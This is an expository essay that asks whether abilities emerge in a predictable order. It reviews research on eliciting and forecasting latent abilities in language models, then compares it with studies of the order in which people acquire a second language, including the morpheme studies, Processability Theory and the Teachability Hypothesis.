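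Whether an ability counts as latent or absent under pass@k depends on the length of the chain. The model sometimes solved pairs at the first attempt, so the ability to combine two functions counts as latent. With a 1% success rate on chains of four, 128 attempts at each chain would solve about 72% of them if all were equally likely to be solved. On longer chains the success rate is close to zero, so the ability counts as absent, even though the same rule solves chains of every length.

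The parts are a true prerequisite in this experiment because func_16's name doesn't reveal what it does. In more natural tasks, a model may not need to master the parts first. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but that training only on those skills may not be enough to learn the combinations.

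## Can elicitation show which ability comes next?

If skills develop in order and elicitation can reveal them early, the skills a model shows with only a little help at any checkpoint should be the ones it will next show unaided. A developer could then use inexpensive elicitation tests to forecast what the model will soon be able to do.

The idea has a counterpart in the study of children. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term *zone of proximal development* for what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. He held that children will soon do alone what they can now do with help. Suppose two children each solve ten problems on a graded test, and with hints one solves two more and the other solves eight more. Their unaided scores are the same, but Vygotsky would have expected the second child to progress further.

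Dynamic assessment is a kind of testing based on this idea. In one form, the tester gives hints in a fixed order, from a vague reminder to something close to a full solution, and counts how many the child needs. For a language model, the number of bits it takes in during fine-tuning could replace the hint count.

One weakness of the comparison is that Vygotsky thought working with a more capable person helps the child develop, while worked examples in a prompt don't change a model's parameters. Pretraining also continues in the same way whether or not anyone has tested the checkpoint. Help can therefore show which ability comes next only if the rest of the training text supplies what the help supplied.

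### Questions a model answers only with examples

Cui and Sachan (2025), in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, sorted questions into three zones: those a model solves without worked examples, those it solves only with them, and those it fails either way. They tested eight Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 6,703 questions about whether a text is for, against or neutral towards something.

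The size of the middle zone depends on which examples the model gets. Cui and Sachan built a prompt of eight examples for each question, each time adding the candidate that most raised the probability of the right answer. With these prompts, an 8-billion-parameter model was competitive with the 70-billion-parameter ones in mathematics. A standard method that picks similar examples without knowing the answer did about 20% worse on average. Because the search used the right answer, some of the chosen examples may have revealed it, so the middle zone could include questions that the models were far from solving alone.

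To predict the zones, they used item response theory, a set of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Their version is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\left(\theta\cdot\alpha - d + g\,\theta^{c}\cdot\alpha^{c}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *θ* describes the language model's skills, *α* describes how much the question draws on each skill, and *d* is the question's difficulty. The terms marked *c* describe how much the model gains from examples on that question, and *g* is 1 when the prompt contains examples and 0 when it doesn't. If *θ*·*α* − *d* is −0.8, the model has a 31% chance of answering correctly without examples. A gain of 1.5 from examples raises that to 67%.

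A small network computes the question's values from its text, so the method can make predictions for new questions. In the results below, AUC is the chance that the method ranks a correctly answered question above a wrongly answered one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Questions | Worked examples | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | No | 0.83 | 77% |
| Mathematics | Yes | 0.82 | 78% |
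| Attitude of a text | No | 0.77 | 77% |
| Attitude of a text | Yes | 0.66 | 69% |

Cui and Sachan seem to have split their data into training and test sets by individual result rather than by question. If so, the training data often included other language models' results on the test questions, and the method would do worse on new questions. A simpler version, trained only on results from prompts without examples, still had an AUC of 0.77 when predicting success in mathematics with examples. Success with examples therefore depends largely on how hard the question is without them.

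The zones also varied between models. In mathematics, two models shared an average of 84% of the questions they solved alone (as a percentage of the smaller set), but 58% of those they solved only with help. Larger sets overlap more by chance, which could explain part of the difference. Still, if the middle zone shows what each model will learn next, the next step seems to differ between these models.

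Cui and Sachan then fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on the mathematics problems. Average loss during training was highest on problems that had been out of the model's reach, lower on those it had solved with help, and lowest on those it had solved alone. They conclude that the same problems are learnable from examples and from fine-tuning. But the out-of-reach problems probably had a higher loss to begin with, which would raise their average even if the model learned them just as fast. They also say that their method is less suited to following a model across checkpoints, which would be necessary to test which ability comes next.

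### Forecasting emergence by fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, did study checkpoints. They asked whether fine-tuning could show when models would begin to improve on a task if all the available ones scored close to chance. They described the scores with a bent line:

$$\text{score} = B + A\,\max(E - L,\ 0)$$

*L* is the model's pretraining loss, *B* is the score before any improvement, *A* is the slope, and *E* is the loss at which improvement begins. Fine-tuning on the task moved *E* to a higher loss, which weaker models can reach, and more training examples moved it further. With *D* as the number of examples, Snell and colleagues fitted the curve

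$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

and extended it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. Take an invented task with *α* = 1. If improvement begins at a loss of 2.10 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, 1.95 after 1,000 and 1.80 after 100, the forecast for a prompt with ten examples is 1.65.

They fitted the curves to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked the forecasts on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tasks. It worked furthest ahead on MMLU and GSM8K. On MMLU, the first model to improve was trained with 4.3 times as much computing power as the best model used to make the forecast. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on a test of grammatical judgment, and 1.9 on common-sense questions.

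An error of 0.1 in the predicted loss can mean a large difference in model size. On APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, Snell and colleagues forecast that Llama 2 models would begin to improve at a loss about 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter version. They estimated that reaching this loss would take a model with about 325 billion parameters, more than four times as many. They couldn't check the forecast because no Llama 2 model was that large.

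Each of these forecasts estimates when a single task will emerge, so predicting which task comes next requires comparing several forecasts. Each task needed its own curve, so fine-tuning can change the order in which tasks emerge. The forecasts could also put two tasks in the wrong order if their true thresholds are less than 0.1 apart. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out a latent ability or speeds up a change that was already under way. The difference may not matter to a forecaster, but only a latent ability would support the staged view's claim about elicitation.

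Nobody seems to have extended this method directly. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) instead forecasts emergence from a mechanism inside the network. Across 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed, the time at which a previous-token head formed predicted when the model acquired induction, with a rank correlation of .98. The head typically gave 975 steps of warning, about 15% of training. But in an artificial language where looking at the previous token was useful on its own, the same sign falsely predicted the later ability in all ten runs in which that ability was blocked. Howe eliminated these false predictions by requiring a combination of mechanisms. The paper is a single-author preprint about small models and abilities whose mechanisms are already known, so its results need replication.

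### An ability that ordinary prompts do not reach

Park, Okawa and colleagues give the clearest example of an ability that exists before a model shows it in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024). They trained diffusion models on tiny images of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training images. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, while others failed.

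They then tried to help the network in two ways, by exaggerating the colour in the prompt and by changing the network's internal activity in the direction that represented a property such as "blue". Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps, and neither worked before that. They also put the part of the finished network that processes the prompt into earlier checkpoints, which began to work at about the same point in training. The later steps therefore seem to have mostly connected the prompt to an ability that the network already had.

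The order in which the models learned colour and size depended on the images. They learned colour sooner when the red and blue contrasted more, and size sooner when the sizes differed more. As in Saxe and colleagues' linear networks, the models learned the stronger pattern first, and there was no sign that one property was a prerequisite for the other.

It is hard to say how far these results apply to language models. The images had only two or three properties with two values each, and the prompt was a short list of numbers. The researchers also knew exactly which property was missing and how to push the network towards it, while someone testing a language model that fails at algebra usually knows neither. Park, Okawa and colleagues make the broader claim that generative models in general acquire hidden abilities suddenly, but they present it as a hypothesis.

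Their test on photographs of celebrities also casts doubt on the idea that a hidden ability is about to appear. Changing the network's activity produced women wearing hats, a combination missing from the training set, with accuracy rising at around 500,000 steps. Ordinary prompts still failed to produce this combination after 2 million steps.

### Abilities that stay hidden

Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro and Char*, report a similar case in a language model. They fine-tuned checkpoints from across the pretraining of OLMo-1B. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the score without fine-tuning stayed flat across checkpoints. After fine-tuning on the task, every checkpoint scored far higher, and later checkpoints scored higher than earlier ones. Pretraining was evidently improving something useful for the task that the scores without fine-tuning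 did not reveal.

On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, the model showed the opposite pattern. It improved during pretraining, but fine-tuning didn't help, even at early checkpoints where it did badly. This may not contradict the prediction that the next skill to appear should respond to help, because the two tasks got different kinds of help. Sun and Dredze fine-tuned the model on MNLI itself, but used a general collection of instructions for HellaSwag. More relevant examples might have raised its HellaSwag score too.

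A defender of the staged view could say that the ability to do MNLI would have appeared with more pretraining or in a larger model. That may be true, but the prediction is almost impossible to refute, and so not very useful, unless it specifies how much more pretraining or how much larger a model is needed.

The evidence that elicitation can show which ability comes next is stronger when the model is then trained on tasks it can almost do. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that required 2 to 10 operations. The models could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, but almost never those with 15 to 20. Reinforcement learning on the problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on both groups. Training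 on problems that were already familiar or much too difficult did not bring the same gains. This is good evidence that a model is ready to learn the tasks it occasionally gets right. It doesn't show that the model would learn those tasks next in ordinary pretraining, which doesn't select texts to match what the model can almost do.

### The experiment that would test the combined claim

A direct test would use closely spaced checkpoints from one training run and a wide range of tasks, including composite tasks and their parts. At every checkpoint, researchers would measure performance on each task twice, once with a default prompt and once with a fixed amount of elicitation, such as the same number of worked examples, sampled answers and fine-tuning examples for every task. Each task would then have an unaided and an elicited emergence time.

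Comparing the two orders would be a start, but easy tasks will tend to come early in both. A better question is whether help separates the tasks that the model currently fails. Suppose a checkpoint at 100 billion tokens fails 40 tasks unaided, with these invented results:

| At 100 billion tokens | Appears unaided by 200 billion | Does not appear by then |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to help | 12 | 4 |
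| Does not respond | 6 | 18 |

If 75% of the tasks that respond to help appeared by the deadline, compared with 25% of the others, that would support the combined claim. But elicitation would also have to outperform forecasts that take less compute. Liu and colleagues found that the order in which tasks appear in one model predicts the order in another fairly well, and the probabilities that the checkpoint assigns to correct answers might work as well as fine-tuning.

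It is also hard to give every checkpoint the same amount of help. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that long pretraining can make fine-tuning harder, so a fixed budget might help a late checkpoint less than an early one. That study tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint, which would be sensible in elicitation experiments too. The choice of method can even reverse the order in which a model masters skills. When Park, Kaur and Arora used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning on Countdown, the model mastered the different shapes of four-number expressions in the opposite order, although the lower pass mark they used for this comparison may have contributed. Researchers should therefore use at least two elicitation methods, and a network with random parameters as a control.

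Researchers could test for prerequisites by measuring how much help each task needs, then repeating the training run with plurals removed from the text. If plurals are a prerequisite for capitalised plurals, the second model should need many more examples or bits than the first to produce capitalised plurals, but no more than the first to name currencies. Teaching the second model plurals should then reduce the help it needs with capitalised plurals, as teaching multiplication did in Donoway and colleagues' experiment.

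No published study appears to have done this whole experiment. Sun and Dredze come close, but they used different training for different tasks and did not compare the elicited order with the unaided one. Snell and colleagues carefully varied the amount of help, but they used only a few tasks and did not test for prerequisites. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes how a developer applied the same short fine-tuning at successive milestones. Between the end of general pretraining and the end of the next phase, scores rose from 36% to 74% on MATH-500 and from 43% to 74% on a programming test. These benchmark scores do not show an order of skills, and the final checkpoint got three passes through the fine-tuning data while the others got two. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) found that models kept the same ranking after identical light fine-tuning. That helps a developer choose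 between models, but testing the staged view requires a ranking of skills within one model.

### What a failed attempt shows

If help doesn't bring out a skill, the model may lack the skill, it may lack a prerequisite, or the method may be too weak. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a weak method, using reinforcement learning on checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. After 4 billion pretraining tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. But at some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, it worked with some random seeds and failed with others. A single failed run could therefore have wrongly suggested that a checkpoint was incapable of the improvement, even though other runs from the same checkpoint achieved it.

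Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that reinforcement learning can fail when a model lacks basic experience from pretraining. They pretrained models on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, and varied how many of the simplest two-operation problems the models saw in another setting. Reinforcement learning then covered both settings equally. When the new setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to carry their skill over to it. With 1%, they improved even on problems with 20 operations. A tester who saw only the failure might have concluded that the models couldn't handle long problems, when they actually lacked some basic experience of the new setting. The experiments don't show whether much longer reinforcement learning could have made up for that.

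How much a failure should change a tester's mind depends on how often the method works when the ability is there. Let *π* be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability. Let *s* be the method's success rate if the model has it, and *f* the rate of apparent success if it doesn't. After a failure,

$$P(\text{ability} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

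Suppose the prior probability that a model has an ability (*π*) is 50%, and the elicitation method wrongly detects an absent ability 5% of the time (*f*). If the method finds 90% of the abilities that are present (*s*), a failure to find this one lowers the probability from 50% to about 10%. If *s* is 30%, the probability falls only to about 42%. Password-locked models can be used to estimate *s* roughly for complete skills, but not for half-formed ones.

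Several methods that fail for different reasons are much more informative together than one method tried repeatedly. In the experiment with the circles, exaggerated prompts, changes to the network's activity and the borrowed prompt-processing part all failed at first, then began to work at about the same point. Three weak methods are unlikely to have all become strong at once, so the ability was most likely absent before then. When only one method has failed, a tester can supply the suspected missing part and try again. If the model then needs far less training to learn the skill, but as much as before to learn an unrelated one, it probably lacked that part. If nothing changes, the tester still can't tell whether the model lacks something else or the method is too weak.

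## Do people learn a language in a fixed order, and can teaching change it?

Language teaching offers some of the most direct tests of whether help works only once a learner is ready for it. To run those tests, linguists first had to find out whether people learn the parts of a language in a consistent order.

### The morpheme studies

The first evidence came from English morphemes, the smallest units of language that carry meaning. "Played" has two, the verb "play" and the past ending "-ed". In a study published in 1973, Roger Brown recorded three American children learning English as their first language, two of them over five years. He tracked 14 grammatical morphemes, including endings, articles and forms of "to be". *The “Natural Order” of Morpheme Acquisition* (Kwon, 2005) surveys his work and the studies that built on it.

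Brown looked only at places where adult grammar requires the morpheme, called obligatory contexts. After "two", for example, "dog" needs an "-s". Each obligatory context works like a test question, and the child's score is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{times the child supplies the morpheme where it is required}}{\text{times it is required}}$$

A child who says "two dogs", "three cat", "many shoes" and "two car" scores 50% on the plural. Scores were erratic at first, but once a score had stayed above 90% for several recordings in a row, it tended to remain there, so Brown counted the morpheme as acquired at that point. The three children acquired the morphemes at different ages but in roughly the same order. They mastered "-ing" first, then "in", "on" and plural "-s", and third-person "-s" (as in "she runs") much later.

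De Villiers and de Villiers (1973) compared 21 children and ranked the morphemes by how accurately the children used them, which is faster than following children for years. The resulting order was very similar to Brown's. Most second-language researchers adopted some version of this method. Dulay and Burt (1974) studied 11 morphemes in Spanish- and Chinese-speaking children learning English. They analysed the children's speech in three ways, and each gave about the same order for both groups. Bailey, Madden and Krashen (1974) found a similar order in 73 adults.

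The table compares these studies on six morphemes, using the rankings in Kwon's survey. It also includes Hakuta's 1976 study of one Japanese-speaking child. The numbers rank only these six morphemes within each study.

| Morpheme | Brown, first language | Dulay and Burt, children | Bailey and colleagues, adults | Hakuta, Japanese child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "-ing" | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Plural "-s" | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
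| Irregular past ("went") | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Possessive "-'s" | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Articles ("a", "the") | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Third-person "-s" | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The two large second-language studies found similar orders. Their rank correlation is .83, and only about 3% of random orders would match as closely. The orders for Brown's children and Dulay and Burt's learners correlate at only .43, mainly because they differ so much on articles, and about a fifth of random orders would match at least as closely. Kwon prefers to call the order "natural" rather than "universal" because not every learner acquired the morphemes in exactly the same sequence.

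### Accuracy and acquisition

Ranking morphemes by accuracy assumes that learners acquired first whatever they now get right most often. That can be wrong, because learners may start using one form early and improve slowly, and start using another late and improve fast. Here are invented scores for one learner:

| Month | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0% |
| 6 | 40% | 30% |
| 10 | 55% | 80% |
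| 14 | 70% | 95% |
| 20 | 92% | 97% |

The learner starts using A before B but reaches 90% on B first. A researcher who tested this learner only once would rank A ahead in month 6 but B ahead in month 10, so the ranking would depend on when the test took place.

The scoring also doesn't penalize learners for using morphemes where they don't belong. A learner who puts "the" before every noun, saying "the London" and "the happiness", would get nearly full marks wherever English requires "the". Learners could therefore score high on articles by using them everywhere, without knowing much about when English needs them.

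### Krashen's natural order

Stephen Krashen, who had worked on the study of adults, turned these findings into a general theory. According to his natural order hypothesis, learners acquire grammatical forms in a predictable order, whatever order a teacher presents them in. He distinguished unconscious acquisition from the conscious learning of rules. In his view, people can use learned rules to check and correct what they say, but the rules don't become acquired knowledge.

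Some early comparisons fit the claim about teaching. Pica (1983), for instance, compared three groups of adults from Mexico, who had learned English in class, picked it up while living among English speakers, or done both. According to Kwon, Pica found that the accuracy order did not differ significantly between the groups. This is evidence that ordinary lessons don't change the order, though none of these lessons was designed to change it.

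According to Krashen's input hypothesis, a learner at level *i* moves along the order by understanding language that contains the next level, *i* + 1. This resembles Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, except that Krashen's learner doesn't necessarily need a helper. Krashen expected any large supply of understandable language to contain *i* + 1, so teachers wouldn't have to identify it.

The levels are hard to define, though. Suppose a learner scores 85% on "-ing", 60% on plurals and 40% on articles. The next step could be to perfect "-ing", to improve on plurals or to start using the possessive, and an accuracy ranking doesn't show which. Without an independent way to identify *i* + 1, a supporter can always explain a learner's lack of progress by saying that the input lacked it, so no result counts against the hypothesis.

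### Why some morphemes come first

The morpheme studies described an order but did not explain it. Larsen-Freeman (1976), in *An Explanation for the Morpheme Acquisition Order of Second Language Learners*, compared several possible explanations with her own data and found that the order correlated significantly with how often native speakers use each morpheme. Kwon argues that later researchers often tried too hard to find a single cause.

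Goldschneider and DeKeyser (2001) pooled 12 studies with 924 learners of English and described each morpheme by five properties: how easy it is to hear, how complex its meaning is, how regular its form is, its grammatical category, and its frequency. Together these accounted for about 71% of the variation in accuracy. They plausibly explain why "-ing" comes early and third-person "-s" comes late. "-ing" is a whole syllable and always has the same form, while third-person "-s" is usually a single consonant that adds little to the meaning, since the subject already shows who is acting. Sound alone can't explain the order, because the plural, the possessive and third-person "-s" sound alike but come at different points.

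The 71% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Goldschneider and DeKeyser had only six morphemes, and a formula with five adjustable properties can fit six averages closely almost regardless of the true causes. Their properties are still plausible causes, and none of them makes one morpheme a prerequisite for another. For example, a learner doesn't need "-ing" to form a possessive. The order may therefore be just a ranking by difficulty.

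A learner's first language also affects the order. Luk and Shirai (2009) reviewed studies of learners from different backgrounds and found that Spanish speakers mostly followed the natural order, but speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese tended to acquire articles and plural "-s" later than predicted and the possessive earlier. Japanese has no articles and no regular plural ending, but it has a possessive marker that, like the English one, comes between the owner and the thing owned. The child Hakuta studied in the 1970s showed the same pattern, with the possessive second in the table and plurals and articles near the end.

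Murakami and Alexopoulou (2016) tested the idea on about 10,000 exam scripts by learners from seven first-language groups, a far larger sample than in any study from the 1970s. Learners' first language clearly affected how accurately they used six morphemes and the order in which they mastered them. The effect was strongest for morphemes whose meaning some languages don't mark, such as articles. The study measured accuracy in writing, so it provides little evidence about which forms learners first used in speech.

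The linguist Diane Larsen-Freeman recalls that some researchers warned early on about individual variation and the influence of the first language. The first-language account still has trouble explaining the results for Dulay and Burt's Chinese-speaking children, because Chinese has no articles either. There is good evidence that learners tend to acquire English morphemes in a broadly similar order, but not that the order holds whatever their background.

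### Processability Theory

German word order was a better candidate for real stages. A large project called ZISA found that immigrants who had never taken lessons acquired the word-order rules in a clear sequence. Manfred Pienemann, who worked on those data, later built a theory in which each stage depends on the one before. The theory starts from how a fluent speaker assembles a sentence (Pienemann and Lenzing, 2025, *Processability Theory*).

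Take "The child gives the mother two presents." The speaker has the whole idea in mind but has to put it into words one after another. The mental language processor does this with a series of automatic procedures, each of which uses the result of earlier ones:

| Procedure | What it does in this sentence | What a learner can then say |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Word | Finds the word "present" for the idea | "Where?" |
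| 2. Category | Identifies "present" as a noun | "talked", "He drink coffee?" |
| 3. Noun phrase | Joins "two" to "presents" and checks that both are plural | "two kids", "Where they drink coffee?" |
| 4. Verb phrase | Joins "gives" to "the mother" and "two presents" | "Is she drinking coffee?" |
| 5. Sentence | Joins "the child" to the rest and checks that "gives" agrees with it | "she runs", "Where do they drink coffee?" |
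| 6. Subordinate clause | Has no work to do here | "I wonder where they drink coffee" |

The processor can't start a noun phrase until it has identified a noun, and it can't check a verb against its subject until it has both phrases. Pienemann's central hypothesis is that learners acquire these procedures in the order in which a fluent speaker uses them. Beginners who lack the procedures put words together roughly in the order of the ideas.

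Pienemann and Lenzing call this an explanation by constraint. They compare it to why evolution can't simply scale a mouse up to the size of an elephant. The mouse's weight would grow much faster than its muscle strength, and extra food wouldn't help. Similarly, motivation and practice may affect how fast someone learns, but under the theory they can't produce a form that the learner's processor can't handle.

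#### From "When we go home?" to "When will we go home?"

Suppose a learner of English wants to ask when we are going home. At first the learner can say little more than "When?" With the category procedure, the learner can also ask "We go home?" with a rising tone. This question has the word order of a statement, so no grammatical information has to pass between its parts.

At the third stage, the learner puts the question word in front of an otherwise unchanged statement, as in "When we go home?" Learners with various first languages make this error. It is the most they can do with the procedures they have at this stage.

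At the fourth stage, the learner can put an auxiliary verb first, as in "Will we go home?" But in "When will we go home?", the auxiliary comes before the subject because a question word opens the sentence, so the processor also has to match information in the first position with information attached to the auxiliary. The two words belong to different phrases, which only the sentence procedure can connect. Subject-verb agreement, as in "she runs", also connects different phrases, so the theory puts it at the same stage, even though it concerns a word ending rather than word order.

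At the last stage, the learner finds out that indirect questions keep the word order of a statement, as in "I wonder when we will go home," even though that order is wrong in a direct question.

#### Different routes through the stages

The theory fixes the order of the procedures but allows learners to cope with a missing one in different ways. One beginner may say "He is at home?" and another "He at home?" The second habit can keep a learner from completing the order, because forming "Is he at home?" means moving "is" in front of "he", which is impossible for someone who leaves "is" out. Pienemann and Lenzing describe a learner called Bongiovanni who mostly left words out in this way. In 33 recordings over 93 weeks, his word order never got past the third stage.

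First- and second-language learners also take different routes. Children learning German as their first language start by putting the verb at the end, while second-language learners start with subject-verb-object order. The theory allows both orders at the second stage because both are simple enough, but it doesn't explain why the two groups start differently.

Some of the strongest evidence for the theory comes from German speakers learning Swedish. Both languages put the verb second in a main clause, so a sentence that starts with "then" continues with the verb, followed by the subject. The learners still began with subject, verb, object, then produced sentences with the word order of "Then the woman buys chocolate", which is wrong in both languages, and only later put the verb second. This suggests that learners can't use every structure from their first language right away. The result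 is compatible with the evidence on articles, since a first language could affect how accurately people use a form without letting them skip a stage in word order.

Friedmann, Belletti and Rizzi (2021) proposed a different dependency for children learning their first language, in what they call the growing-trees account. Linguists often draw a sentence as a tree, with the verb and its objects in the lowest layers, tense and agreement above them, and question words, topics and links to other clauses at the top. In this account, children acquire the lower layers first. The Hebrew-speaking children in the study first produced simple sentences, then some questions, such as those with "what" and "where", and finally relative clauses, embedded clauses and "why" questions. "Why" looks like an ordinary question word, but in their analysis it sits higher in the tree, which would explain why it comes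 later. But higher layers also tend to involve longer sentences and more complex meanings, so the order alone doesn't prove that children need the lower layers first.

#### Does the order of building fix the order of learning?

The inference from how people speak fluently to how they learn has a gap. A speaker must have a subject before making a verb agree with it, but the subject can be a single pronoun. To say "she runs", a learner must match "she" with "runs" but doesn't have to match two words within the noun phrase, as in "two kids". Someone might therefore learn subject-verb agreement before agreement within a phrase. Pienemann and Lenzing could reply that even a pronoun has to go into a noun phrase. But then the prerequisite is the ability to build a noun phrase, while their usual evidence for the third stage in learning word endings is the ability to match words inside one.

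*A Critical Review on The Components of Processability Theory* (Peker and Toprak-Çelen, 2020) describes a study by Alhawary (2003), who interviewed nine American students of Arabic every two weeks for an academic year. The students acquired subject-verb agreement before noun-adjective agreement, the reverse of the order Processability Theory predicts. Pienemann and Lenzing, however, cite Mansouri (2005) as evidence that the theory's predictions hold for Arabic.

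### Counting the first productive use

Processability Theory counts a form as acquired when a learner first uses it productively, a test called the emergence criterion. For word order, this requires at least three examples with different words. For an ending, the learner must use it on different words ("eats", "sleeps") and vary the endings on the same word ("walk", "walks", "walked").

For example, an 11-year-old German boy in Lenzing's data played a game in which a visitor from Mars meets someone from Earth. Across his tasks he produced six fifth-stage questions, including "What language do you have?" and "When do you come from the Mars with a spaceship?", which put him at stage five. His single sixth-stage structure was too little evidence to place him higher. He also asked "What do you can eat at the Mars?", but mistakes like that don't affect the result.

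Pienemann and Lenzing prefer this criterion because the theory predicts when a learner becomes able to use a procedure, and the learner may still use it irregularly for years afterward. They also cite research showing that accuracy and development don't necessarily correlate. Using Brown's 90% mark would place the same ability much later, and the delay could differ from one form to another.

The demand for variety is meant to exclude memorised phrases. One primary-school child asked "What do you eat?", which looks like a fifth-stage question, but also asked "What do you elephant?" to mean "Do you have an elephant in your picture?" The child had evidently memorised "What do you" as a single piece and added whatever word seemed useful. In a study of 24 German children beginning English, fixed phrases made up about 15% of what they said after a year, and single words made up another 77%.

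The criterion depends heavily on how much the learner says. Suppose a learner produces a correct fifth-stage question on 10% of attempts, independently each time. The chance of at least three correct questions is 7% with 10 attempts and 78% with 40. Pienemann and Lenzing ask for recordings with many opportunities to use each form, which helps, but two researchers could still assign the same learner to different stages if one recorded more speech.

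The choice of criterion also affects how well the theory fits the morpheme studies. The theory predicts that regular "-ed" will develop before the plural in "two kids", and that this plural will develop before third-person "-s". Brown's children and Dulay and Burt's learners did master third-person "-s" late, but they mastered the plural before "-ed". The plural results don't refute the theory, because learners may have started using "-ed" early and often left it out. Also, a plural without a number, such as "kids", needs only the category procedure. For the same reasons, it is difficult to use the morpheme studies as support for the theory.

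### Teaching a later stage early

Pienemann's Teachability Hypothesis holds that teaching can't make a learner skip a stage, but that it helps if it covers the next stage. In his 1984 study, Pienemann taught Italian-speaking children in Germany to put the verb before the subject when another element opens a German sentence. Children who were one stage away from this rule began to use it in their own speech, while those further back did not.

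Later studies have mostly supported the first claim. Baten (2019) taught a fourth-stage feature of German case to 18 learners at the second and third stages, and none skipped a stage. However, the third-stage learners had no stage to skip, which weakens this evidence. Even if all 18 had started at the second stage, a teaching method that makes 10% of learners skip a stage would have about a 15% chance of producing no skips.

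The evidence that teaching the next stage helps is mixed. Spada and Lightbown (1999) and Baten found that only some of the learners who were ready for the next stage reached it. Some learners who were not ready for the taught structure still moved up one stage. Baten argued that readiness doesn't guarantee progress and that lessons on a later stage can move a learner to the next one. This explanation fits the hypothesis, but it makes readiness a poor predictor of who will benefit from a lesson.

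An experiment in three Sydney primary schools had clearer results. After more than two years of Italian, almost all the children were still at the first stage. Di Biase and the teachers then taught plural endings on nouns, followed by agreement between nouns and adjectives. In half the classes, teachers corrected only the form they were currently teaching, while in the others they corrected whatever they liked. More than two months after the last lesson, every child in the first group had reached the third stage, compared with 63% in the second. Both groups had the same sequence of lessons, so the difference suggests that focused correction speeds up learning, but the experiment didn't test whether a different sequence would have worked just as well.

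#### The Chinese experiment

In *Natural or Artificial*, Zhang and Lantolf (2015) tried to get students to skip a stage. They took four university students at the second stage of Chinese, which uses subject-verb-object order, and taught them a fourth-stage structure that puts the object first, as in "Pizza tā yě chī le" (word for word, "Pizza he also ate"). Their method followed Vygotsky's tradition, which holds that good instruction leads development. Zhang and Lantolf report that the students learned the fourth-stage structure without first producing the third-stage one, and conclude that teaching can create a route that differs from the natural one.

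Four students are enough in principle to test the hypothesis, because it predicts that no learner can skip a stage. The main objection is that the students might have been able to produce the missing third-stage structure but had no reason to. Pienemann and, separately, Baten and Keßler pointed out that Chinese never requires the structure the study used for that stage.

The objection is fair, but it doesn't settle whether students can skip a stage. A better test would create situations, both before and after the lessons, in which the third-stage structure is the natural choice. If students reliably used the fourth-stage structure but still couldn't produce the third-stage one, they would have skipped a stage. If they could produce both, the researcher would need frequent recordings to see which came first.

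The two sides also disagreed about what the experiment was testing. Zhang and Lantolf called the Teachability Hypothesis a corollary of Processability Theory, so evidence against the hypothesis would count against the theory. Pienemann replied that the connection was limited, and Lantolf and Zhang (2015) answered him later that year in *Response to Pienemann's Critique of Zhang and Lantolf (2015)*. Pienemann has a point historically, since he proposed the hypothesis well before the theory. But he and Lenzing now describe it as one of the hypotheses "entailed in" the theory and derive the claim that learners cannot skip stages from the order of the procedures, so a confirmed skip would be evidence against the theory too.

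### Could any result refute the theory?

Processability Theory is arguably hard to falsify. If a learner seems to skip a stage, a defender can say that the learner had no need for the structure. If a form appears too early, the defender can say that it may be a memorised phrase. If a learner uses a form only twice, the defender can say that this is too few uses to show the learner has acquired it. Each reply may be correct in a given case, but together they could explain away almost any exception, particularly if researchers choose a reply after seeing the data.

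Pienemann and Lenzing answer that the theory makes explicit predictions, with tests set out in advance. Its formal grammar shows which structures require information to pass between words or phrases, so researchers can work out predictions for a language that nobody has yet studied in this way. They add that every test of a hypothesis relies on other assumptions, which philosophers call the Quine–Duhem thesis. Galileo's evidence for the moons of Jupiter, for example, depended on assumptions about his telescope. In their view, researchers who use different assumptions and methods are not testing the theory's own predictions.

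The answer works well against critics who cite uneven accuracy, because the theory makes no prediction about whether accuracy is steady. De Bot, Lowie and Verspoor (2007) argued that learners have no steady stages because their accuracy goes up and down, but this variation doesn't contradict the theory. The same reply applies to Peker and Toprak-Çelen's complaint that an advanced learner can still make mistakes with simple noun phrases.

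It works less well against studies like Alhawary's, which repeatedly recorded learners' speech and examined the structures the theory ranks. Defenders may find a specific fault in such a study, but they can't dismiss it just because its results contradict the theory. Galileo's case also counts against them, because other astronomers could check for the moons with their own telescopes.

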